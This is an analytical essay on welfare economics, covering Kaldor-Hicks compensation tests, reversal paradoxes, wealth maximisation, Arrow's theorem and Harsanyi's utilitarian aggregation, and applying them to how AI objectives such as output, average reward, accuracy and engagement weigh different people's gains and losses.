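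What a person would pay for something depends on what she can afford. Suppose Ana would part with a family ring for $3,000 and Cleo would pay up to $10,000 for it. If Cleo steals the ring, the sum of the CVs is $7,000, so the theft passes the test. Now suppose Cleo owns the ring and would part with it for $3,000. Ana badly wants it but can spare only $1,500, so if she steals it, the theft fails. Lozada raises this objection and notes that it leaves aside effects on incentives. Those effects are large, because people who expect thefts buy locks and stop buying rings. Both thefts would probably fail a fuller calculation, but because of the cost of the locks, not because the thief took someone else's ring. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, conclude that measures of efficiency based on ability to pay favour the wealthy.

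Hicks had hoped to avoid this sort of weighting. He compared the older method of adding up satisfactions to combining the readings of many different thermometers, which is impossible without choosing weights. But adding CVs is also a choice of weights, because it counts every dollar equally. Cleo could compensate Ana because her 30 exceeds Ana's 2, but if she never does, that comparison doesn't settle whether the change was good.

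### When a change and its reversal both pass

Tibor Scitovsky found a more basic problem in 1941. When there is more than one kind of good, a move from A to B and the move back to A can both pass Kaldor's test.

Suppose there are two goods, x and y. Person 1 gets utility 2x + y from her share, and person 2 gets x + 2y. State A has 4 units of x and no y, and state B has 4 units of y and no x.

| Goods | Person 1's share | Person 2's share | Utilities |
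|---|---|---|---|
| State A, 4 units of x | 1 | 3 | (2, 3) |
| State B, 4 units of y | 3 | 1 | (3, 2) |
| B's goods re-divided | 2.25 | 1.75 | (2.25, 3.5) |
| A's goods re-divided | 1.75 | 2.25 | (3.5, 2.25) |

Re-dividing B's goods gives (2.25, 3.5), which is better for both people than A, so the move from A to B passes. Re-dividing A's goods gives (3.5, 2.25), which is better for both than B, so the move from B to A also passes. Both moves pass because in each state the person who benefits less from the goods holds most of them, so re-dividing the other state's goods could make both people better off. An AI system that applied the test literally and acted on each result would switch between A and B forever, without ever carrying out the re-division that justified each switch.

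Scitovsky proposed a double test, under which B is better than A if the move from A to B passes Kaldor's test and the move from B to A fails it. This amounts to requiring a change to pass both Kaldor's test and Hicks's. If the moves in both directions pass Kaldor's test, the double test avoids endorsing both by leaving A and B unranked.

The double test can also rank the same two sets of goods either way, depending on how people happen to have divided them. If the two people divided B's 4 units equally, they would have utilities of (2, 4), and the double test would rank this above A, since no division of A's goods is better for both. If they divided A's 4 units equally, they would have (4, 2), which the double test would rank above B. Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that a comparison of two situations should depend on all the profiles each makes possible. On his criterion, B would be better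 than A only if, for every division of A's goods, some division of B's goods were better for both people. In this example, B's goods offer more to person 2 when person 1's utility is below about 2.67, and A's goods offer more when it is above. Samuelson's criterion therefore avoids a reversal here only by ranking neither situation above the other.

Gorman (1955) proved that the double test can also give inconsistent results over a sequence of choices. We can extend the example with a state C, in which the two people equally divide 4 units of a third good. Each unit gives person 1 a utility of 1 and person 2 a utility of 1.75, so their utilities are (2, 3.5).

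C ranks above A, because it is better for person 2 and no worse for person 1, and no division of A's goods beats C. B ranks above C, because B's goods could give (2, 4), while no division of C's goods could beat B's (3, 2). Yet the double test doesn't rank B above A. A system that considered the changes one at a time would go from A to C and then to B, leaving person 2 with 2 instead of the 3 she had in A. The same system would reject a direct move from A to B, so she would keep her 3.

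Lozada adds a case in which a change that makes everyone worse off passes Kaldor's test. Person 1 starts with 2 units of x and person 2 with 2 units of y, which gives each a utility of 4. Production of both goods then rises to 2.1 units, but person 1 gets all the y and person 2 gets all the x, so each has a utility of only 2.1. The change passes because swapping the goods back would give each of them 4.2. It would fail a test that adds up CVs, since both people lose. The definition based on re-division is simpler to write down and give to a machine, but it doesn't require anyone to gain.

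### Positive sums with nothing gained

In 1974, Robin Boadway discovered a flaw in adding up compensating variations (CVs). The sum can be positive even when the goods have only changed hands and no re-division could make everyone better off.

Suppose Adam and Eve have 5 loaves of bread and 4 bottles of wine between them. Adam cares only about bread. Eve's utility is the square root of the product of her loaves and bottles. At first Adam has 1 loaf, and Eve has 4 loaves and all the wine, for a utility of 4. At these quantities Eve would trade a loaf for a bottle, so bread and wine have the same price, say $1.

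Three loaves now go from Eve to Adam, leaving her with 1 loaf, 4 bottles and a utility of 2. Because bread is now scarce for her, its price rises to $4. Adam's CV is $12, because he could give up $12 worth of bread and still have his original loaf. Eve's bread and wine are worth $8, but she would need at least $16 to regain her old utility at the new prices, by buying 2 loaves and 8 bottles, so her CV is −$8. The CVs sum to +$4, so the change passes.

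But Adam can't compensate Eve and still come out ahead. The $16 basket contains 8 bottles, and only 4 exist. With 4 bottles, Eve needs all 4 of her old loaves to be as well off as before, so Adam would have to return everything he gained. The sum of CVs measures his gain at prices that would change if he compensated her.

Moving the three loaves back also passes the test. The price of bread falls to $1 again, Eve's CV is +$4 and Adam's is −$3, so the sum is +$1.

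Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, built a general argument on this paradox. The sum can be positive without a potential Pareto improvement, so it can reverse itself even where Kaldor's original test does not, as it does with the bread and wine. If the government can make lump-sum transfers (ones that don't depend on anything people do, and so waste nothing), a positive sum is necessary for a potential Pareto improvement but not sufficient, so the sum can only be used to rule changes out. They also argue that the ethical judgments built into the sum are indefensible.

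They also show that the sum is consistent only if all households have almost identical preferences of a special kind. Roughly, each household would spend an extra thousand dollars on the same mix of goods. Compensation would then leave demand, and so prices, unchanged. Blackorby and Donaldson note that real economies do not meet this condition. Ana and Cleo would not meet it if Ana spent the thousand dollars on food and Cleo spent it on shares or travel.

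### Efficiency measured in dollars, apples and hours

Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis*, argues that the problem begins with the idea that one can separate a change into an efficient part and a distributive part. Advocates of the test treat the change itself as a question of efficiency, because it makes the total larger, and compensation as a question of equity, because it only moves money around. Ellerman claims that this division depends on which good is used as the measure.

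His example comes from a law and economics textbook by David Friedman. Mary values her apple at 50 cents and John values it at a dollar. She sells it to him for 75 cents. Measured in money, moving the apple from Mary to John creates 50 cents of value, while moving the 75 cents from John to Mary creates none, since a dollar is worth a dollar to everyone. The total would therefore rise just as much if John stole the apple.

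Value can also be measured in apples. An apple is worth a dollar to John, so he values the 75 cents at three quarters of an apple. An apple is worth only 50 cents to Mary, so she values the same money at one and a half apples. Moving the money from John to Mary therefore creates three quarters of an apple's worth of value, while moving the apple creates none, since an apple is worth an apple to everyone. The payment is now the efficient part of the trade and moving the apple only affects distribution, so an economist who measured in apples would recommend that John pay Mary 75 cents whether or not he got the apple.

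The same thing happens in the budget example if we measure in hours of work instead of dollars. Suppose Ana and Cleo each work 2,000 hours a year under S and value an hour at their hourly pay, $5 for Ana and $80 for Cleo. Under Q, Ana loses the equivalent of 400 hours and Cleo gains 375, so Q fails. Under R, Ana gains 1,600 hours and Cleo loses 150, so R passes. Measuring in hours gives each of Ana's dollars sixteen times the weight of Cleo's, although nobody explicitly chose that distributional weight.

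A defender of the usual method can reply that compensation should be measured in money because it would normally be paid in money. This is a good reply if Cleo is going to pay, since she can find $2,000 for Ana far more easily than she can do 400 hours of Ana's chores. If nobody is going to pay, the compensation is imaginary in either form, and it is hard to see why imaginary dollars should count for more than imaginary chores. Ellerman's argument is compatible with the claim that Cleo *could* compensate Ana in money, but it undermines the inference that Q therefore makes society as a whole richer in some sense that is independent of distribution.

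### How often reversals happen

Lawyers and philosophers have cited Scitovsky's paradox as a reason to abandon cost-benefit analysis. Just and colleagues argue that this is an overreaction, because the conditions for a reversal rarely arise in practical appraisals.

Suppose first that an economy's production possibilities stay fixed. Most goods are normal, meaning that people want more of them as they get richer. For a change involving normal goods, each person would demand at least as much to forgo it as she would pay to get it, counting a loser's sums as negative. A reversal needs the total that people would pay to be positive and the total that they would demand to be negative, which can't happen if this holds for everyone. So a reversal needs an inferior good, one that people want less of as they get richer.

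If production possibilities change, reversals can occur with normal goods, but only if the old and new possibilities cross, so that the economy can make more of some combinations than before and less of others. This happens in the A and B example, because each state has only the good that the other lacks. Just and colleagues expect crossings to be unusual, since a new technology or road normally lets the economy produce at least as much of everything. They add that governments usually have more than two options, because they can scale projects up and down, and that reversals disappear once the comparison includes the best options available. In the example, the best options are the equal divisions, with utilities of (4, 2) and (2, 4). Kaldor's test produces no reversal between them because the move fails in both directions, so the test would not help an adviser choose between them.

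The proof for normal goods doesn't remove the paradox of the bread and wine, because it measures compensation in units of a good rather than at changing market prices. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, adding up compensating variations is consistent if there is only one good, if relative prices stay the same (as cost-benefit studies normally assume), or if people never substitute a good that has become cheaper for one that has become more expensive.

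It is reasonable to assume constant relative prices when evaluating a bridge or a bus route, so an adviser on local projects could add up CVs with little risk of contradicting itself. That assumption is much less accurate for changes that move wages and prices across the whole economy, as wide use of AI systems might. An adviser on national automation policy should therefore also check whether the reverse change would pass. Neither limiting the test to local projects nor checking for reversals helps Ana, who loses 2 under Q in an example with one good, fixed prices and no possibility of reversal.

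### Whether everyone gains in the long run

Hicks suggested a defence in 1941 that does address Ana's loss. On this view, even if she loses from one change, she will gain from others, so a society that consistently followed the test would eventually make nearly everyone better off. HET Website compares this to the idea of wealth trickling down, and reports Ian Little's reply that nothing guarantees the losers a later gain.

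Whether Hicks or Little is right depends on how gains and losses fall over time. Suppose a government makes ten decisions like Q, and each time one household chosen at random gains 30, another loses 2 and the third is unaffected. A single gain more than covers losses in all nine other decisions, so a household ends up behind only if it never gains and loses at least once, which has a probability of about 1.7%. Under these conditions Hicks's argument is very strong, and even a cautious household might well vote for the test in advance.

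But chance doesn't pick the winners if the amounts people would accept depend on their income. Suppose the government has to put a noisy facility next to one of the three houses, and each household would accept 5% of its yearly income to live with the noise. That is 0.5 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 8 for Cleo. The loss is smallest if the facility goes next to Ana, and each later facility goes there too, as long as she would accept less than 2 for it. Repetition therefore makes her worse off, and as she becomes poorer, the amount she would accept falls, which makes her house even more likely to be chosen.

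Even where luck evens out, it may do so too late. Four changes like Q in a row would leave Ana with 2, and a promise of gains in the following decade wouldn't pay her rent. People's positions also carry over from one change to the next. Someone with only one trade can lose it and then have no way to benefit from the next innovation.

The long-run argument is therefore a prediction about who will gain and who will lose, and it needs evidence. An AI system that makes many decisions could record each household's gains and losses to test the prediction. If the same households lost every time, the argument would fail for that system, and its operator would have to either stop relying on the Kaldor-Hicks test or start compensating the losers.

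### Compensation that somebody pays

Hicks took compensation seriously, although people remember him for a test that does not require it. He wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims", enough to give sound policy a bad name. He did not think the losers should always be compensated, because some losses come from risks that people could have foreseen. But he wanted economists to judge each reform together with some measure of compensation, such as a change in taxes.

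Actually compensating the losers removes most of the problems with the tests. Just and colleagues point out that reversals cannot then occur, since each step is a Pareto improvement. Payment also meets Ellerman's objection, because everyone is better off whichever good is used as the measure. But requiring payment means returning to the Pareto criterion, which depends on a baseline and gives power to anyone who claims to have lost.

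Hicks noted that almost any way of raising money for compensation will affect production, and that the appraisal must count this effect. Suppose that taxing Cleo to pay Ana 2 wastes another 1.5. Q's net gain easily covers that waste. A policy that gave Cleo 3 and took 2 from Ana would pass the test by 1 if compensation were only hypothetical, but would fail if the government had to pay it. Hicks expected that economists would have to reject many reforms with small gains for this reason.

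The requirement to compensate also doesn't determine how much to pay. Under Q, Cleo could give Ana anything from 2 to 30 without leaving either of them worse off than under S. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* observes that many different redistributions can make a reform better for everyone, so society needs some criterion for choosing among them before it can act.

In practice, who receives compensation has often depended on political power. Lozada contrasts the US Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay when it takes someone's property, with the lack of similar protection for workers who lose their jobs because of a change in trade policy. Under the same distinction, a farmer whose land the government takes for a data centre would be paid, but a translator whose clients switch to a language model would not.

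The Windfall Clause of 2020 was one of the earliest proposals for sharing the gains from AI more widely. Under it, AI firms would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that grew enormous relative to the world economy. Applying the clause would require measuring a firm's profits and the world's output, but not any individual's losses, so it would share gains without necessarily compensating anyone. If competition between AI firms passed most of the benefit to customers through lower prices, profits would stay small and the clause would pay out nothing, even if many people had lost their incomes.

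The principle of universal benefit that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn support would require estimating the risks that building superintelligence imposes on people, but again not anyone's lost income. A scheme meant to actually pay the compensation that Kaldor's test treats as hypothetical would have to estimate every loser's CV. For the translator, that would mean estimating her lost fees, perhaps the value she placed on the work, and whatever she gained from cheaper services. She is the best source for much of this information, but she has a reason to exaggerate her loss.

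Paying every household the same amount can compensate losers without requiring anyone to prove a loss. Under Q, a dividend of 2 per household, funded by a levy of 6 on Cleo, would give (10, 42, 186). Ana would be back where she started, and Ben and Cleo would be ahead. But the levy is three times what it would cost to compensate Ana alone, and the gap widens with the population. In a country of a hundred households with the same single loser, a dividend large enough to restore Ana's income would cost 200, far more than the 30 that Cleo gained.

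## Totals and averages that ignore who gains

Adding up the three households' incomes ranks the budget options Q, P, S, R, as the Kaldor-Hicks test does, but without referring to compensation. This sum is probably the simplest objective an engineer could give the budget adviser. It is distribution-blind, meaning it depends only on a total or average and ignores who gets what. Such a measure has the form W = F(w₁ + … + wₙ), where F increases with the total. With a fixed population, the average is the total divided by a constant, so it produces the same ranking.

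Today's incomes of (10, 40, 160) add up to 210, as do (70, 70, 70) and (0, 0, 210). An optimiser able to bring about any of the three would rank them equally, so its choice would depend on something arbitrary, such as the order in which the program lists them, or on trivial costs. If each payment to a household cost a dollar to process, giving everything to Cleo would come out two dollars ahead, because it takes one payment instead of three.

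It is sometimes desirable for a measure not to depend on who gains. If Ana and Cleo swapped incomes, the total would stay the same, and most people would agree that a fair measure shouldn't depend on which of them has which income. But a measure can have this property and still be sensitive to inequality. The sum of the square roots of the incomes also stays the same after a swap, yet it is 25.1 for (70, 70, 70) and only 14.5 for (0, 0, 210).

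### Why willingness to pay favours the rich

Incomes are easy to add because they are already in dollars. To add up benefits such as cleaner air or a quieter street, economists usually estimate how much each person would pay for them. Suppose Cleo would pay at most $1,000 a year for a park near her house, and Ana would pay at most $100 a year for one near hers. If the government can build only one and chooses the park with the higher total willingness to pay, it will build Cleo's.

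Suppose utility is the natural logarithm of income. A person's highest offer is the payment that would exactly cancel the benefit, so Cleo's park is worth ln(160,000/159,000), or about 0.0063, to her. Ana's park is worth ln(10,000/9,900), or about 0.0101, to her. Ana would gain 60% more from her park than Cleo would from hers, but Ana's offer is a tenth the size because she has so much less to spend.

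Nyborg, in *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making*, derives the general relation for small projects. Let λᵢ be person i's marginal utility of income, which is how much an extra dollar adds to her utility. If she would pay WTPᵢ for a project and it costs her Cᵢ, her utility changes by

ΔUᵢ = λᵢ(WTPᵢ − Cᵢ).

If a social welfare function gives a weight of vᵢ to changes in her utility, social welfare changes by

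ΔW = Σ vᵢλᵢ(WTPᵢ − Cᵢ).

Standard cost-benefit analysis adds up the terms in brackets and leaves out the weights. The result measures social welfare only if vᵢλᵢ is the same for everybody, which requires vᵢ to be proportional to 1/λᵢ. This gives less weight to the utility of people whom an extra dollar would help more. With logarithmic utility, λᵢ is 1 divided by income, so the unweighted sum treats one unit of Cleo's utility as worth 16 units of Ana's. Nyborg also cites research by Layard and colleagues, who used happiness surveys from 50 countries to estimate that marginal utility falls by 1.26% when income rises by 1%. At that rate, the factor is about 33 instead of 16. The estimate depends on the assumption that people in different circumstances use the happiness scale in similar ways.

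Some textbooks avoid the question of weights by assuming that the government has already redistributed as much income as it thinks best. Nyborg replies that this assumption involves a judgment about weights too. If a dollar still does more for Ana than for Cleo, and the government sees no benefit in moving another one to Ana, it must value Ana's utility less than Cleo's. If the government instead stopped because further taxes would waste too much, a dollar for Ana would still be worth more to society than a dollar for Cleo, so the unweighted sum would not measure welfare.

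The bias can arise even if nobody considers distribution. In Nyborg's example, a government has to run a power line through one of two recreation areas. Both areas have the same number of visitors, with the same tastes, but the visitors to one are richer, which the government doesn't know. An accurate study of willingness to pay leads it to protect the richer visitors' area, although either route would cause the same loss of utility.

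### Posner's case for maximising wealth

In the 1970s, the American legal scholar Richard Posner argued that common-law judges, who develop the law through their decisions, have generally decided hard cases in ways that maximise society's wealth, and that they should. By wealth he meant the total value people place on what they have, measured by what they would pay for it, rather than the amount of money they hold. Someone who pays $4 for a thing when she would have paid up to $5 is $1 wealthier.

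Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, explains why the principle of wealth maximization is useful before rejecting it. Suppose a candy maker's noisy machine disturbs the doctor next door, and no court has yet decided whose rights prevail. Stopping the machine would cost the candy maker $10, and the noise costs the doctor $9. Either ruling leaves one of them worse off than the other ruling would, so the Pareto criterion cannot rank the two rulings. If bargaining cost nothing, the machine would run whatever the court decided, because the candy maker could buy the doctor's consent. If bargaining costs more than $1, a ruling for the doctor stops the machine and loses $1 of wealth. A judge following Posner's principle therefore rules for the candy maker, and the doctor receives no compensation.

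Willingness to pay is also easier to observe than happiness. Posner thought economic analysis had some claim to be a coherent and attractive basis for ethical judgments, and was less sure that utilitarianism did.

Dworkin objects that more wealth is not good in itself. In his example, Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, which costs less than the two men would have spent on haggling. Wealth has risen by $1, but Dworkin argues that society is no better in any respect, so there is no gain to weigh against the injustice to Derek. He suggests that people who think otherwise may be picturing society as one person who has swapped a $2 book for a $3 book.

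The example does not mention how rich the two men are. If Derek had Ana's income and Amartya had Cleo's, then with logarithmic utility Derek's loss would be more than ten times Amartya's gain. If they had equal incomes, Amartya's gain would be about one and a half times Derek's loss, which makes Dworkin's claim that the transfer improves nothing harder to accept. Even then, the improvement would be that the book does more for Amartya than it did for Derek. The extra dollar is only evidence of that, so Dworkin still seems right that wealth has no value of its own.

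A defender of Posner could say that a society seeking to maximise wealth would ban such seizures and make Amartya buy the book. Dworkin replies that Posner favours market exchange because a sale proves that the buyer values the thing more than the seller does. Where a sale is impractical, Posner wants judges to impose the result they think a market would have produced. A tyrant who already knew both men's prices would learn nothing from a sale. Judges rarely know people's prices, but a model trained on millions of purchases might predict them quite accurately, which would weaken this reason for requiring a sale.

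The amount of wealth can also depend on who owns what at the start. If Dworkin won the annual lottery for the right to buy Wimbledon tickets at £5, he would not sell them for £50, but if he lost, he would not pay £20 for them. When many people value things this way, the distribution that maximises wealth depends on the order in which goods change hands. Dworkin suggests counting a transfer as an improvement only if it is one both by what people would pay and by what they would accept, and leaving other cases undecided.

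In a 1985 reply to his critics, Posner argued that rules that maximise wealth tend to agree with social welfare and moral intuition in the long run, because they encourage people to produce and trade, which provides the means to pursue other goals. Dworkin had already separated several versions of the claim that wealth is valuable for what it leads to. More wealth might reduce poverty automatically, or it might give a society the means to reduce poverty if it chose to. Or wealth might be a good enough proxy for happiness that judges would produce more happiness by aiming at wealth than by aiming at happiness directly.

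All three versions are empirical claims that could be true in one setting and false in another. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that a proxy that works for judges would also work for a strong optimiser. The claim about means is the most plausible, but the extra wealth helps Ana only if somebody spends some of it on her.

### Output, reward, error and engagement

Many AI objectives are totals or averages, though developers rarely describe them as theories of distribution. Korinek and Balwit point out that total utility is the same as total consumption if each person's utility is linear in consumption, so that an extra dollar always does the same amount of good. An engineer who tells a system to maximise a country's output, or the combined surplus of buyers and sellers in a market, is in effect assuming that an extra dollar does as much good for Ana as for Cleo.

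O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object to output as a goal, however it is shared. They argue that building advanced AI in an economy that aims at endless growth could amount to training it to pursue growth at people's expense. They would replace maximisation with satisficing, which means aiming for enough, as defined by people's needs and the limits of the environment. They also report that extra income does not significantly improve wellbeing once people have met their needs. By contrast, the estimate by Layard and colleagues implies that a 10% rise in income would still do Cleo about half as much good as it would do Ana, which is a reason to care who receives output but not a reason to stop producing more.

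In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and its objective is usually another average, the mean reward over the situations it meets. When those situations are requests from users, each user's weight is her share of the requests. If Cleo sends 80% of them and Ana 5%, a one-point improvement in the answers Cleo gets would offset a sixteen-point decline in the answers Ana gets. An average over requests therefore doesn't count each person equally, although an engineer could correct for this by averaging over users instead.

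Prediction models usually minimise average error. Rosenfeld and Xu treat accuracy as a scarce resource, because a model from a limited class cannot predict correctly for everyone, and the choice of model determines who gets correct predictions. Suppose nine tenths of patients belong to a majority group and the rest to a minority group, and a diagnostic model is right for 90% of each group. A new version is right for 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority. Average accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%, but the minority's error rate rises from 10% to 40%.

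If a group makes up a share s of the population, the average still rises as long as the group loses less than (1 − s)/s points for each point everyone else gains. That limit is nine points for a group of 10% and 99 points for a group of 1%. The arithmetic shows how large a loss an average can hide, but not how often real models have such losses. Reporting each group's error rate separately would reveal this loss if the developer knew which groups to check.

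Even equal error rates would ignore how much an accurate prediction matters to each person. Rosenfeld and Xu suggest multiplying each correct prediction by its value to the user, so that a correct cancer diagnosis could count for more than a correct diagnosis of a cold. The result is still a total, but of benefits instead of correct predictions. However, users know these values and the developer does not, and users who want accurate predictions have a reason to exaggerate them.

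Engagement, the time or attention that people give to a platform, is a worse measure than income because more of it may not benefit anyone. Three people who each spend an hour on a social network add as much to the total as one person who scrolls compulsively for three hours. Rosenfeld and Xu note that platforms can increase their share of people's time by encouraging overuse instead of offering more value. They connect this to the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's idea of phishing equilibria, in which firms profit by exploiting their customers' psychological weaknesses. When a system raises engagement this way, users have no gains to share with one another.

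### Leaving redistribution to taxes

A defender of totals can agree that a dollar matters more to Ana than to Cleo and still want the adviser to choose Q, so long as the government then taxes Cleo to help Ana. R raises Ana's income to 18 by taking 12 from Cleo, and a third of that money is lost. Suppose the government chose Q instead and raised Ana's income from 8 to 18 by taxing Cleo, again losing a third of what it collected. Cleo would pay 15, leaving incomes of (18, 40, 175). Ana and Ben would have the same incomes as under R, and Cleo would have 27 more. R would be better for Cleo only if more than three quarters of the tax were lost.

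Hylland and Zeckhauser gave a general version of this argument in 1979. As Nyborg reports it, under certain conditions a government maximises social welfare by ranking projects by their unweighted net benefits and using the income tax to redistribute. This can hold even when taxes discourage work. Kaplow and Shavell made a similar argument about legal rules in 1994. If courts made rich defendants pay more than poor ones for the same accident, they would slightly discourage people from becoming rich, as a higher income tax would, and also lead people to take too much or too little care to avoid accidents. A tax could move the same amount of money from rich to poor without distorting how much care people take. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that sets prices, because charging people according to their income would discourage earning and also deter some customers from buying things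 that cost little to supply.

This is a strong argument against adjusting every decision to favour the poor, but it does not support maximising the total across the whole of government. Taxing Cleo after Q would lower total income from 238 to 233, so an adviser that controlled both the budget and the taxes, and cared only about the total, would choose Q without the tax and leave Ana on 8. The argument works only if a separate decision-maker sets taxes with distribution in mind. Dworkin describes a similar division of labour, in which courts pursue wealth alone because legislatures handle everything else.

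In a democracy, that other decision-maker may not act. Nyborg imagines a politician who must vote for project A or project B. A has the larger total, but she thinks it will reduce social welfare unless the losers receive compensation. Taxes are not on the agenda, and by the time they are, she may have lost her seat or lack a majority. If she always votes for the larger total and the redistribution never comes, she may contribute to a steady decline in what she regards as welfare. The developer of a hiring or lending model has even less influence over taxes than she does. A developer could reasonably maximise a total if the tax system already offsets most of the effects, but not merely because a government could offset them.

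The argument also assumes that one government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Balwit observe that AI systems can affect people almost instantly anywhere in the world, while most laws and regulations are national. If Cleo owns an AI company in one country and Ana loses work in another, Cleo's government can tax the gain of 30 but has no duty to send any of it to Ana, and the government that does have a duty to compensate her can tax little of that gain. O'Neill and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the AI industry, which relies on insecure data work concentrated in the Global South while a few companies in the Global North capture the value. The problem is much smaller for a system that plans a city's bus routes, because most of its winners and losers pay taxes to the same government.

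This also assumes that money can make up for the losses. Money can replace most of a lost wage, but it cannot help a patient who has died because a diagnostic model worked badly for people like her. Society can pay people in advance for accepting small risks, but only if it knows who bears them, and income tax records don't show that. Some harms also damage the institutions that would have to redistribute the gains. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a system that is supposed to provide social engagement but creates echo chambers and weakens democratic processes. O'Neill and colleagues warn that concentrated power and weaker democratic governance could leave institutions less able to cope with technological shocks. If Q had that effect, choosing it would make the tax on Cleo less likely.

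Finally, the government must still have something to tax. Suppose that 150 of today's 210 comes from wages, which the government taxes at 25%, and 60 from profits, which it taxes at 10%. Its revenue is 43.5. Automation then raises the total to 238, of which 60 is wages and 178 is profits. Revenue falls by a quarter, to 32.8, although the country is richer. Raising the tax on profits to about 16% would restore the lost revenue. O'Neill and colleagues argue that if AI replaced most human labour, governments would need measures such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Redistribution might even waste less in such an economy, because output would fall little if people were discouraged from working. But owners can often move profits abroad more easily than workers can move their jobs, and the owners who would lose most from a higher tax would also have the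 most money to spend on opposing it.

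## Adding up utilities and comparing people

An adviser who believes that a dollar does more for Ana than for Cleo could add up utilities instead of dollars. That requires comparing Ana's utility with Cleo's, which many mid-twentieth-century economists thought was meaningless. Kenneth Arrow agreed, and his 1951 impossibility theorem shows how little a society can do if it avoids such comparisons.

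### Arrow's theorem

Arrow looked for a procedure that combines people's rankings of the options into one social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that the procedure should meet.

- **Unrestricted domain.** It works whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering.** It always produces a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
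- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How it ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Arrow proved that when several people choose among three or more options, no procedure meets all five.

Majority voting can fail to produce an ordering. Suppose the government has $3,000 to give away. Option A gives $2,000 to Ana and $1,000 to Ben, option B gives $2,000 to Ben and $1,000 to Cleo, and option C gives $2,000 to Cleo and $1,000 to Ana. Ben and Cleo prefer B to A, Ana and Cleo prefer C to B, and Ana and Ben prefer A to C. Whichever option the government picks, a majority prefers another.

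Scoring by rank avoids cycles but violates independence. In the budget example, give each household's favourite option 3 points, the next 2, and so on, splitting the points for ties. Q then gets 4 points and S gets 3. If all three households came to like P least, Q and S would tie at 6, although no household had changed its mind about Q and S. This happens because scoring by rank treats the number of options a household ranks between Q and S as a sign of how strongly it prefers one to the other. Independence rules out that inference, which leaves the procedure with no information about strength of preference.

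Arrow would not have regretted this, since he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this statement to the influence of Pareto, Robbins and Hicks. On Arrow's view, even measuring each household's feelings perfectly would not help the adviser. Each person's scale can be changed independently, so the adviser would learn no more from the size of Ana's loss under Q than from its direction, and Arrow's theorem would still apply.

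If one unit of utility means the same for Ana as for Cleo, the adviser can escape Arrow's theorem by ranking options by the sum of utilities. This ranking is complete, respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and compares Q with S using only people's utilities in those two options. But ranking by the product of utilities, or by the lowest utility, can also meet these conditions if the data support the comparisons each rule needs, so escaping the theorem is not a reason to prefer the sum.

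### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

John Harsanyi made such an argument in his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He accepted that the old idea of welfare as a sum of intuitively measurable utilities had not survived criticism from Pareto's followers. He instead derived the sum from assumptions about how people and societies should rank risky prospects.

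These assumptions use a kind of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s, which measures preferences by the gambles a person would accept. For example, Ana's worst option, Q, might have utility 0 and her best, R, utility 1. If she is indifferent between P for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of R and a 70% chance of Q, her utility for P is 0.3. Such numbers exist if her ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, she must rank all lotteries consistently, tiny changes in probability must not cause jumps in her ranking, and mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third must not reverse her preference between them.

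Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lays out the premises of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem.

1. Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility.
2. Society's ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
3. Society's ranking respects the Pareto principle. In particular, if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

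It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities represents society's ranking:

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x).

For example, suppose two people have utilities of (4, 0) in one outcome, (0, 4) in another and (2, 2) in a third. A fair coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) gives each person an expected utility of 2, so both are indifferent between the toss and (2, 2) for certain. By premise 3, society must be indifferent too. By premise 2, society values the toss at the average of its scores for (4, 0) and (0, 4), so that average must equal its score for (2, 2). The product of utilities fails this test because it gives the toss a score of 0 and (2, 2) a score of 4. A sum passes, with or without weights. The same reasoning applies to every mixture of outcomes, so society's score can't curve as utilities rise, which makes it a weighted sum plus a constant.

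*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later writers repaired in several ways. Pareto indifference alone also allows some weights to be zero or negative. To make them positive, Harsanyi needs the stronger half of the Pareto principle, under which society prefers a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

### Where the weights come from

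Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. Brandl (2020) says in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* that Harsanyi's work left open how to assign them. Suppose income measures each household's utility, so that nobody minds risk. Equal weights then make Q the best option. Multiplying Ana's weight by 5 makes R the best, and multiplying Ben's by 12 instead makes P the best. All three sums satisfy Harsanyi's premises, so those premises can't settle the disagreement between Ana and Cleo.

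Writing the formula without weights does not remove them. As *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out, they can be absorbed into the utility functions. If Ana's weight is 5, the adviser can multiply all her utilities by 5 and take a plain sum. The new utilities represent her preferences just as well as the old ones. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes from this that no version of the theorem can guarantee equal weights unless the scales of the utilities already mean something.

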